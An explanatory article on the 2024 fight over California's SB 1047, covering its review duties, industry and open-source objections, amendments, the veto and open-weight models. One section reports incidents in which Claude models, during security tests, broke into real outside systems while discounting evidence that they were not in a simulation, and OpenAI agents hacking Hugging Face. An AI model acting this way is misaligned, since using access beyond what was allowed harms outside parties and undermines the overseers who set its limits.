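# Industry, open-source and accelerationist opposition to mandatory review of AI models before release

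## What SB 1047 required and who opposed it

Pre-deployment review is any duty to have an artificial intelligence model assessed before its release, whether by the developer, an outside evaluator or a government. In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed such a duty on developers of the largest models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate gave final approval 30 to 9 the next day, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Its opponents included venture capital firms, Meta, developers of open AI models, and accelerationists, who hold that faster technological progress is the greater good and that slowing it leads to more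 deaths and less wealth.

### Weights, thresholds and kinds of review

Training adjusts an AI model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. A common modification is fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training it further on new data. Fine-tuning takes very little data. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications that put the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. The committee compared this with OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change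 after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens.

A compute threshold is a legal cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That number is a rough proxy for the model's power, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. A data center performing 10^20 operations a second, the smallest that the bill classed as a "computing cluster", would need about twelve days at full speed to reach the threshold. In June 2024, the committee estimated that training the most advanced models had taken about a tenth of the threshold amount. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable threshold at 10^25.

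Systems of review differ in who assesses the model and whether the assessor can stop a release. Under developer testing, the company tests its own model and decides whether to release it. In a third-party audit, an independent firm also checks whether the company followed the rules and reports its findings, but it cannot stop the release. Under binding outside evaluation, the company cannot release the model without the evaluator's approval. Under government approval, a public agency licenses each model, much as drug regulators approve medicines.

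### The enrolled bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text, the version that both houses passed and sent to Newsom. It covered a model if training took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

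The duties all referred to "critical harm", which covered four kinds of harm. The first was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The third was the same level of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The fourth was any other harm of comparable gravity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model had not caused or "materially enabled".

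Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for unreasonable risks of critical harm, how the tests allowed for later modification of the model, and what would trigger a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

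Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. These rules also applied to internal use for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

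Most of the outside scrutiny came after release. The bill required a senior officer to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of release, and developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Starting January 1, 2026, it required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year and to publish a redacted report. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required cloud operators to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

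The Attorney General could sue over violations. Developers who breached the safety duties faced civil penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the cost threshold. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

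SB 1047 therefore relied on developers to test their own models, with a yearly third-party audit. It required neither a license nor an audit before each release, so a company could launch a new model between audits. But the bill banned unsafe releases whatever the developer's own tests suggested. The company would first decide whether a release was safe, and a court could overrule it, usually afterward. A court might in principle have stopped a release beforehand with an injunction. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, noted in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

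### Opponents and supporters

Investors led the public campaign. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm also known as a16z, wrote to Wiener on August 2 that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds had invested in nearly 100 AI development firms, including open-source developers. Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies, organized a letter in June. More than 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Such startups often build products on models that larger companies train, so a rule that made the larger companies cautious could hurt the startups even if it didn't apply to them. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener replied to both investors in a public letter about what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". The National Venture Capital Association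 (NVCA, 2024), the investors' trade body, asked for a veto in September on behalf of what it described as hundreds of firms and portfolio companies.

Meta had a stake in the bill because it published the weights of its Llama models. The newest version, Llama 3, had drawn 20 million downloads since April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Kevin McKinley, a policy manager at Meta, told the newspaper's editorial board that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on open-source innovation. Google, which sold access to its own leading models, also objected. It told lawmakers that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup (2024) reported.

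Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed an *Open Letter* in September 2024 calling for a veto of SB 1047. He signed as a professor at New York University, his other position. By mid-month, the letter's 228 signatories included academics such as Ion Stoica of Berkeley, many startup founders and several people from Andreessen Horowitz. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the "effective accelerationism" movement, signed as head of the hardware startup Extropic and warned that "regulatory ambiguity" would paralyze small companies.

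Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) took a milder position. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit that trains open models, and Hugging Face runs a site where developers share models. In their August 8 letter, they asked for substantial changes, including clearer definitions and duties proportionate to what each developer could control, but did not ask lawmakers to drop the subject. They also praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

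The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups represented companies that would have borne compliance costs or that used the models in their businesses. Some members of Wiener's own party also opposed the bill. In a letter of August 7, Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House committee with jurisdiction over AI, argued that the science of testing models was too immature to support the bill's duties and that the bill would damage the Bay Area's economy (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California members of the House, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo from Silicon Valley districts, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed.

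The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped found modern AI, supported it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked for changes in July and signaled that it could support an amended bill. In its June analysis, the Assembly committee made the supporters' case, arguing that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that the large developers already claimed to follow. It also quoted current and former employees of AI companies, who had warned that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". On this view, a legal duty would make careless companies keep their safety promises while adding little burden for careful ones.

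### What changed between June and August

Much of the criticism addressed text that lawmakers later removed. Early drafts contained a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could give assurance, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capability. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* criticized this provision for demanding that developers guarantee against misuse. The Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee agreed that the timing was confusing and removed the exemption in June.

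The June amendments also made the bill stricter. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before each release. This would have made outside evaluation binding, but the committee could still accurately write that the bill created no state licensing regime, because a private firm would have issued the certificate. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) shows that Y Combinator's letter appeared days after the amendments. The California Legislature's July 3 text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced the certificate requirement with a yearly audit.

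Opponents also objected to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee developers, and to the requirement that a company officer certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz said the perjury provision would expose founders to criminal liability for judgment calls about uncertain risks. Wiener dropped both on August 15, as the Los Angeles Times confirmed the next day, and the changes entered the printed bill on August 19. Existing law on false documents still applied to the new statements of compliance, so an officer who lied to the state could still face penalties.

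| Provision | After the June amendments | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No Division; the Government Operations Agency issues rules, subject to a nine-member board |
| Developer's declaration | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the Attorney General |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
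| Outside auditor | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit, from 2026 |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, at a cost above $10 million |
| Specific tests | Named before training | Recorded before release |
| Civil penalty, first violation | Up to 10 percent of development cost, excluding labor | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, after harm or imminent threat |

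The amendments did not win over the main opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), dated August 23, acknowledged the changes on perjury and the timing of training but called the bill "fundamentally flawed". It still objected to liability for other people's modifications, vague standards, duties on cloud providers and the use of computing power to measure danger. All of these objections applied to the enrolled text. People who had read warnings in July about perjury charges and a powerful new regulator had little reason to know that those warnings did not apply to it.

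### The veto

Newsom's stated reasons only partly overlapped with the industry's. Newsom (2024) objected that a law for the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. This was a fair reading of the bill, because although the state could have lowered the threshold for computing operations starting in 2027, the $100 million floor would still have excluded cheaper models, however much harm they could do. The committee had conceded in June that closing that gap might require new legislation. Newsom's objection is in some tension with the opponents' concern for startups, because a law that covered smaller models would have covered more small companies.

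Newsom also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a model operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Wiener's bill rested instead on the premise that a sufficiently powerful model is dangerous in itself, because its developer cannot know in advance who will use it or for what. Newsom wanted more evidence before writing that premise into law. After the veto, he convened experts to propose a framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

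Governor Newsom sided with Wiener against many of the bill's critics on two points. The Chamber of Commerce had asked for a national approach, but Newsom said a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, saying that the state needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

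## Whether review slows innovation and protects large companies

Industry opponents of the bill went further than Newsom. They doubted that anyone could test for catastrophic risk and argued that review would punish developers for other people's crimes, delay useful technology and hurt startups more than large companies.

### Whether sound tests exist

Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, complained to Wiener that SB 1047 was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He wrote that companies and governments were still working out which benchmarks to use. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer electronics companies, likewise told Newsom that no standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse or error in the most advanced models. Lofgren called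 the science immature in her letter for the House Science Committee Democrats, and objected that the bill would make firms follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had not yet issued.

Lofgren overstated the bill's demands. Under both the June draft and the enrolled text, developers had to "consider" applicable guidance but did not have to follow it. Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that NIST had published a detailed draft on misuse risks in July, and that the largest developers had already made testing commitments to the White House and in Seoul. *Setting the Record Straight*, a rebuttal to a later letter from House Democrats, made much the same points. Meta was among the companies with voluntary testing commitments, as Senator Wiener's office later noted, so it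 was opposing a legal requirement to do roughly what it had already volunteered to do.

Still, a promise to run tests doesn't show that the tests work. A company that keeps a voluntary promise with a poor test risks little, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have found afterward that the same test fell short of reasonable care. Auditors would also have had difficulty judging the tests because they too lacked standard metrics, as a16z (2024) pointed out in its August 2 letter. The bill partly addressed this by letting courts compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers. Such a standard can rise as the science improves, but it gives little guidance to the first developer to face a new kind of risk. Wiener replied that a state that waited for completely clear standards would never legislate.

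Other critics doubted the danger. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, called the harms the bill aimed to prevent "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. Lofgren wanted lawmakers to concentrate on demonstrated problems such as deepfakes and discrimination. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that people were mistaking AI's ability to sound intelligent for real intelligence. VentureBeat, covering LeCun's dispute with Hinton over the bill, reported that LeCun also thought fears of catastrophe were premature and could harm open research. Wiener replied that SB 1047 did not depend on "Terminator" scenarios but addressed dangers such as new pathogens and cyberattacks on power grids and banks, which OpenAI, Anthropic and national security experts also took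 seriously.

Later evidence on biology favors the skeptics, at least for the models of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. This counts against the fear that a chatbot could quickly turn an amateur into a competent laboratory worker. The trial did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists, and its results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

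The evidence on cyberattacks and autonomous behavior supports the opposite conclusion. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

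LeCun, who has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about incidents of this kind, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had done what their operators asked, in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". That explanation fits the configuration error at Anthropic, but it also supports requiring developers to secure their systems. LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI under proper safety standards would be safer than building jet aircraft (Park Ji-eun, 2026, in the Korean outlet iNews24), but aviation regulators make such standards compulsory.

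None of these incidents came close to a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it. The bill's ban on unsafe releases would not have prevented them either, because the ban exempted testing. The relevant provisions would have required developers to secure a model and prepare a means of shutting it down before training began, and to report incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The incidents show that models can do unauthorized damage without a malicious user, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

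### Whether the law should govern models or their uses

Many opponents thought the law should punish people who misuse AI, not regulate the models. Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, called for "zero liability at the model layer" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He described models as neutral tools, much like databases, and argued that they let criminals carry out phishing and other familiar attacks faster and at larger scale. He therefore wanted governments to pursue the criminals and invest in AI for defense. Y Combinator's letter placed responsibility for misuse "with those who abuse these tools", as Silicon Republic reported. NVCA wanted rules for specific high-risk applications. In August, a16z added that federal law already prohibited biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

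The argument for regulating how models are used is that the same model can write a poem, diagnose a patient or help plan an attack, and its developer cannot foresee every use. But punishment after an attack comes too late for the victims and may not deter someone planning mass murder. There may also be no criminal to punish when a model breaks into a company's systems during a test. The developer can test the model and add safeguards before millions of people have access to it.

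Midha also claimed that developers would have to prove a negative, that nobody could use their models for hazardous purposes. This resembled the "limited duty exemption" in early drafts, but on June 18, the day before a16z published the interview, the Assembly committee had considered amendments to remove that exemption. The remaining standard was "reasonable assurance". In its August letter, a16z quoted the bill's statement that this did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty", and made the fairer objection that nobody could tell how much assurance was enough. The enrolled bill changed the standard to "reasonable care", a familiar idea in negligence law, but courts would still have had to work out what it meant for AI.

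The most alarming claim was that developers could go to prison. Midha said that no rational founder would "risk jail time", and Y Combinator warned in its letter that developers could be jailed for failing to anticipate misuse. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* described a hypothetical perjury investigation after a criminal used an innocent-looking AI email in a phishing attack. Wiener (2024) replied on July 1, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that perjury requires a knowing lie under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not qualify. In its August letter, a16z accepted that this was "generally correct", but added that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would bury the useful information. This was a reasonable criticism of a clause that Wiener soon dropped, but it did not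 support the claim that developers could be jailed for failing to foresee misuse.

Wiener, too, was wrong about civil liability, and understated the state's power to act early. He wrote to investors that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But the June draft already allowed court action over an imminent threat to public safety. Section 22606 of the enrolled bill likewise allowed penalties over such threats, and over harm far short of a catastrophe. It listed injunctions and damages separately, without repeating the condition about harm or imminent threats.

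Wiener also argued that developers of any size could already be sued under tort law if their models contributed to harm. The venture capital firm a16z replied that software contracts often bar negligence claims for purely economic losses. This limit would matter less after a catastrophe, because most victims would have no contract with the developer and would sue over deaths, injuries or damaged property. But a16z was right that the bill added duties and penalties to existing law.

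Midha argued that such liability was unfair, comparing it to blaming a carmaker for a crash in a car that its driver had modified. But American carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards before selling them, and they can be sued over defects, though they do not need government approval for each model. SB 1047 resembled this arrangement, although federal car standards are far more specific than the bill's duty of reasonable care.

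In September 2026 the investor David Sacks, who had served as President Trump's AI adviser, said he preferred product liability to approvals. This position is less absolute than Midha's, since it makes developers pay for harm their models cause. The prospect of lawsuits could encourage testing without delaying releases, but a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called in June 2026 for funding model testing but rejected mandatory approvals. He had recommended licensing to the Senate in 2023, as Wiener pointed out to Lofgren. SB 1047 contained no approval requirement, so Sacks's and Altman's objections to approvals do not apply directly to it.

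### What delay costs

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, gave the accelerationist argument its best-known form in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that technology is the main source of economic growth and better lives, and that AI will save people from disease, accidents and war. He concludes that slowing AI lets people die whom it could have saved, and calls this "a form of murder". He treats "existential risk" and the precautionary principle as slogans in a campaign against technology.

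The argument depends on how the benefits lost to delay compare with the expected harm that review prevents. If a model would produce benefits worth *B* a month, delaying it by *D* months loses *D* × *B*. If review also reduces the probability of a catastrophe by *p*, and the catastrophe would cause a loss *H*, the expected benefit of review is *p* × *H*. Accelerationists usually assume that *B* is very large and *p* is close to zero. Supporters of review think that *p* is large enough to matter and that *H* could include permanent losses. Wiener added that a disaster could destroy public trust and with it the industry's freedom to experiment, so careless releases could also cause delay.

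SB 1047 required no license, so *D* would have had no fixed length. It would have been the time spent on any testing, documentation and legal advice beyond what the company would have done anyway, plus any time spent fixing an unreasonable risk. The delay might have been short for a company that already tested carefully, but a cautious legal department could have made it longer.

In 2026, OpenAI voluntarily shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers may have waited only about a month for a comparable product, although this was a different model and the dates do not show how much of the wait the safety tests caused. The episode shows that a developer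 may find a delay worthwhile even when it bears the commercial cost, but it does not show how long a legal review would take.

On June 12 of the same year, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that LeCun compared the measure to banning the printing press. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could not decide when to release its models again. But the government acted after release and under its own export powers, so the nineteen-day interruption is poor evidence of how long developer testing under SB 1047 would have taken.

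Regulation can delay products without prohibiting them. In its August letter, a16z cited two examples from the European Union, where Meta withheld a multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, and Apple delayed AI features. Apple, however, was concerned about a law on competition in digital markets, whose duties differed from those a catastrophe test would impose.

Opponents saw delay as more dangerous because of competition with China. The firm warned that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up, and Midha called the bill a kind of "asymmetric warfare against ourselves". SIIA and CTA feared that the bill would drive users to less safe foreign models. The strength of this argument depends on how long the delay is compared with the American lead. A few extra days of testing would matter less than a delay of several months, especially if a company can keep developing its next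 model during the tests. A law that led researchers to leave or companies to stop publishing their work could do more lasting damage.

Wiener replied that moving away would not help, because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California. a16z correctly pointed out that the bill's text did not state this, and argued that courts presume state laws apply only within the state. The bill's reach over companies elsewhere therefore depended on general legal principles. Wiener also said that earlier predictions of an exodus, such as those about California's privacy law, had not come true. a16z countered by citing Tesla's move to Texas and a loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023. Those events show that companies and jobs can leave California, but they are little evidence of how many would leave over one safety law.

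### Whether startups would bear the cost

The firm's political case centered on "Little Tech", its name for startups. Large companies have "armies of lawyers", a16z wrote, while startups spend most of their money on computing power and would have to hire expensive outside counsel. On this view, safety rules protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Fortune noted that this suspicion had grown after Altman asked Congress for AI regulation in 2023. Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, which suggests that they did not expect to benefit from it, but a law can burden every company and still hurt smaller ones more.

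A fixed cost weighs more heavily on a smaller project. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million per model would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run, but only 0.5 percent to a $1 billion run. The effect on startups therefore depends on whether the law would cover them.

Midha argued that it soon would. As computing became cheaper and algorithms more efficient, he said, the threshold would expand to cover many more models. The following calculation tests the claim about prices. Assume that one AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The time needed to reach SB 1047's compute threshold is:

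10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, this run costs about $139 million. A model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations would therefore pass both tests, and the bill would cover it. But the cost falls with the rental price:

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Above the $100 million floor? |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $208 million | Yes |
| $2 | $139 million | Yes |
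| $1 | $69 million | No |

If chip time costs less than about $1.44 an hour, the run costs less than $100 million and is exempt. Faster chips at the same price have the same effect, as do more efficient algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Falling costs would therefore have removed models of a given size from the bill's coverage, the opposite of what Midha predicted, and made it easier for a dangerous model to go unreviewed.

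Rising spending could still have brought more companies under the law. The August letter said that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, citing companies that had raised more than that from investors. However, the bill counted the computing cost of training a single model, not a company's total funding. Midha asked whether salaries and data purchases would count toward the floor. Under the June draft's definition they would not, though it was less clear how to treat earlier or failed training runs.

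The letter also misapplied the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, not to training a new one. It counted at least three existing models trained with more computing power than that and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. The letter was right that fine-tuning had no minimum cost at that stage. But on the same assumptions as before, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million, far more than most startups would spend on adapting a model.

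Y Combinator objected that the compute threshold might not reflect a model's danger as technology changed, according to ITPro. Wiener accepted the concern as legitimate but defended 10^26 operations as a way to exempt smaller models that testers had already examined for hazardous capabilities. A compute threshold can exempt most startups from a law even if it measures risk poorly.

Review might also burden startups indirectly, by raising the price of large models or restricting access to them. Studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in 2018, offer evidence on such burdens. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave. The entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. *Privacy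 and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of suppliers for European visitors fell by 15 percent, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, partly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. Both overall effects had faded by the end of the year, though the effect on advertising suppliers persisted.

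These findings support the claim that regulation can reduce entry and favor large suppliers. The direct effect of a law like SB 1047 would probably be smaller, since the GDPR applied to businesses of every size that handled Europeans' personal data. Websites' tendency to keep their largest suppliers may be more relevant. Businesses that buy AI services could also prefer a large developer with an audited model, even if the law did not cover its smaller competitors.

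Lawmakers can limit the direct burden by exempting companies with little revenue. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed this for SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, by adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to the definition of a large developer. The stated aim was to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The threshold would have protected a startup that raised and spent large sums on training before it had many customers, but it would also have exempted that startup from a large developer's duties however dangerous its model was.

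## Whether open-weight models can be reviewed

A revenue exemption would not help a startup that lost access to the open-weight models it builds on. Opponents expected SB 1047 to make larger companies keep their weights private, because the bill gave developers duties for copies of their models they no longer controlled.

### The argument from lost control

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch for suspicious use, block a customer, repair a safeguard or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies on other people's machines, and anyone can retrain them. A duty to keep later versions safe would therefore make the developer responsible for changes it could not see or prevent. With penalties of $10 million or more at stake, cautious lawyers would advise the company not to publish.

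Meta's Rob Sherman complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", the Washington Examiner reported. Y Combinator focused on the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", which it said could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro. The coalition letter published by the R Street Institute acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier of capability.

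Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected to the draft bill's requirement for tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives, the bill's term for certain copies and modified versions of a covered model. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. But a word processor barely helps a kidnapper, whereas the bill concerned models that materially enabled mass casualties or comparable harm. The journalist Timothy B. Lee offered a closer comparison in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in Understanding AI. A truck full of fertilizer and diesel fuel can be used as a bomb, and the truck contributes a good deal to the attack, yet truck manufacturers do not have to certify that their trucks won't be used this way.

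Opponents also said the public would lose the benefits of open weights. Open weights let startups and universities adapt an advanced model without paying to train one, and let outside researchers test a model directly. The R Street coalition said they had been essential to research on safety and on how models work internally. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar point about competition at a Y Combinator event in July 2024. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions, warned that SB 1047 would increase reliance on proprietary systems.

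Few of these benefits were at immediate risk. Meta's largest model in July 2024, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. Lee was concerned about the next generation of models. If training costs rose above $100 million but stayed low enough for Meta to keep giving models away, he expected the bill to split the market into strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones.

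### What the enrolled text required

Lawmakers answered the kill-switch objection by amending the bill. In his July 1 letter to the investors, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener wrote that an amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz replied a month later that the draft applied this limit only to derivatives, not to the original model. The firm had read the draft's definition correctly, but the California Legislature's enrolled text applied the limit to both, so a company could publish weights without building in a way to disable every copy.

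The firm had also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch and that startups might suddenly lose a model if the state ordered a shutdown. The enrolled bill did not specify a shutdown mechanism, so a developer could presumably comply by being able to turn off its own servers. A startup running downloaded weights would have been safer from a shutdown order than one renting access to a closed model.

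Developers still had to allow for later modification in the required tests, and both the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unsafe releases extended to derivatives. This part of the opponents' objection still applied after the amendments, although a duty of reasonable care does not require a developer to guarantee safety, and a court would presumably have considered which precautions were feasible. Lee noted that nobody knew whether a court would also weigh a model's benefits, such as its use in finding security flaws, against the damage from one attack.

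The definition of a derivative covered unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed by means other than fine-tuning. It covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out cheap fine-tuning, a common way to strip a model of its safeguards. The drafters may not have intended this.

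Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations or more instead made a company the developer of a new covered model. On the earlier assumptions of 4 × 10^14 operations a second and $2 per chip-hour, such a run takes about 21 million chip-hours, hence the estimate of $42 million. The bill's $10 million floor buys about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which gives three bands:

| Fine-tuning run | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Position under the enrolled text |
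|---|---|---|
| Up to 7.2 × 10^24 operations | Up to $10 million | Apparently outside the fine-tuning clause |
| More than that, but less than 3 × 10^25 | $10 million to $42 million | Derivative of the original developer's model |
| 3 × 10^25 or more | $42 million or more | New covered model with a new developer |

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $4 an hour, which is not a high price, and performs roughly 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second. On those figures, the largest band would start at about $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz claimed in August that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law. But under the enrolled text, a startup that spent a few hundred thousand dollars adapting an open-weight model would not have become its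 developer.

The bill gave less protection to the company that published the original weights. It defined post-training modification as changing a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning and removing safeguards, and set no minimum cost. The developer's tests therefore had to account for cheap changes, even if the resulting copy was not legally a derivative. If someone used such a copy in an attack, the Attorney General could also have argued that releasing the original had materially enabled the harm.

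Publishing weights could also have prolonged the paperwork. Developers had to file a compliance statement every year while a covered model remained in public use, and they could not end public use of a model once others had copies that they could not recall.

Mozilla still opposed the bill when it reached Newsom, partly because it saw no statutory requirement to update the compute thresholds as AI proved safe. The enrolled text did require yearly regulations to keep the thresholds aimed at models that posed a significant risk. It left that judgment to the state agency and its board, which had one seat for the open-source community.

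### Testing a release that nobody can undo

Supporters of review saw the same facts as a reason to assess open-weight models before publication. A developer that discovers a danger after release can add a safeguard to a closed model or withdraw it, but it cannot do either for open-weight copies that others have downloaded. An assessment of an open-weight model can therefore prevent harm only if it comes before publication. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Lee that if SB 1047 stopped some open releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Lee accepted this reasoning for threats to human survival but found it dubious for more ordinary risks.

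This reply makes testing more important but does not show that it can be done well. Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards in place reveals little about what people will be able to do with it. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, OpenAI accepted that a rigorous assessment should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make.

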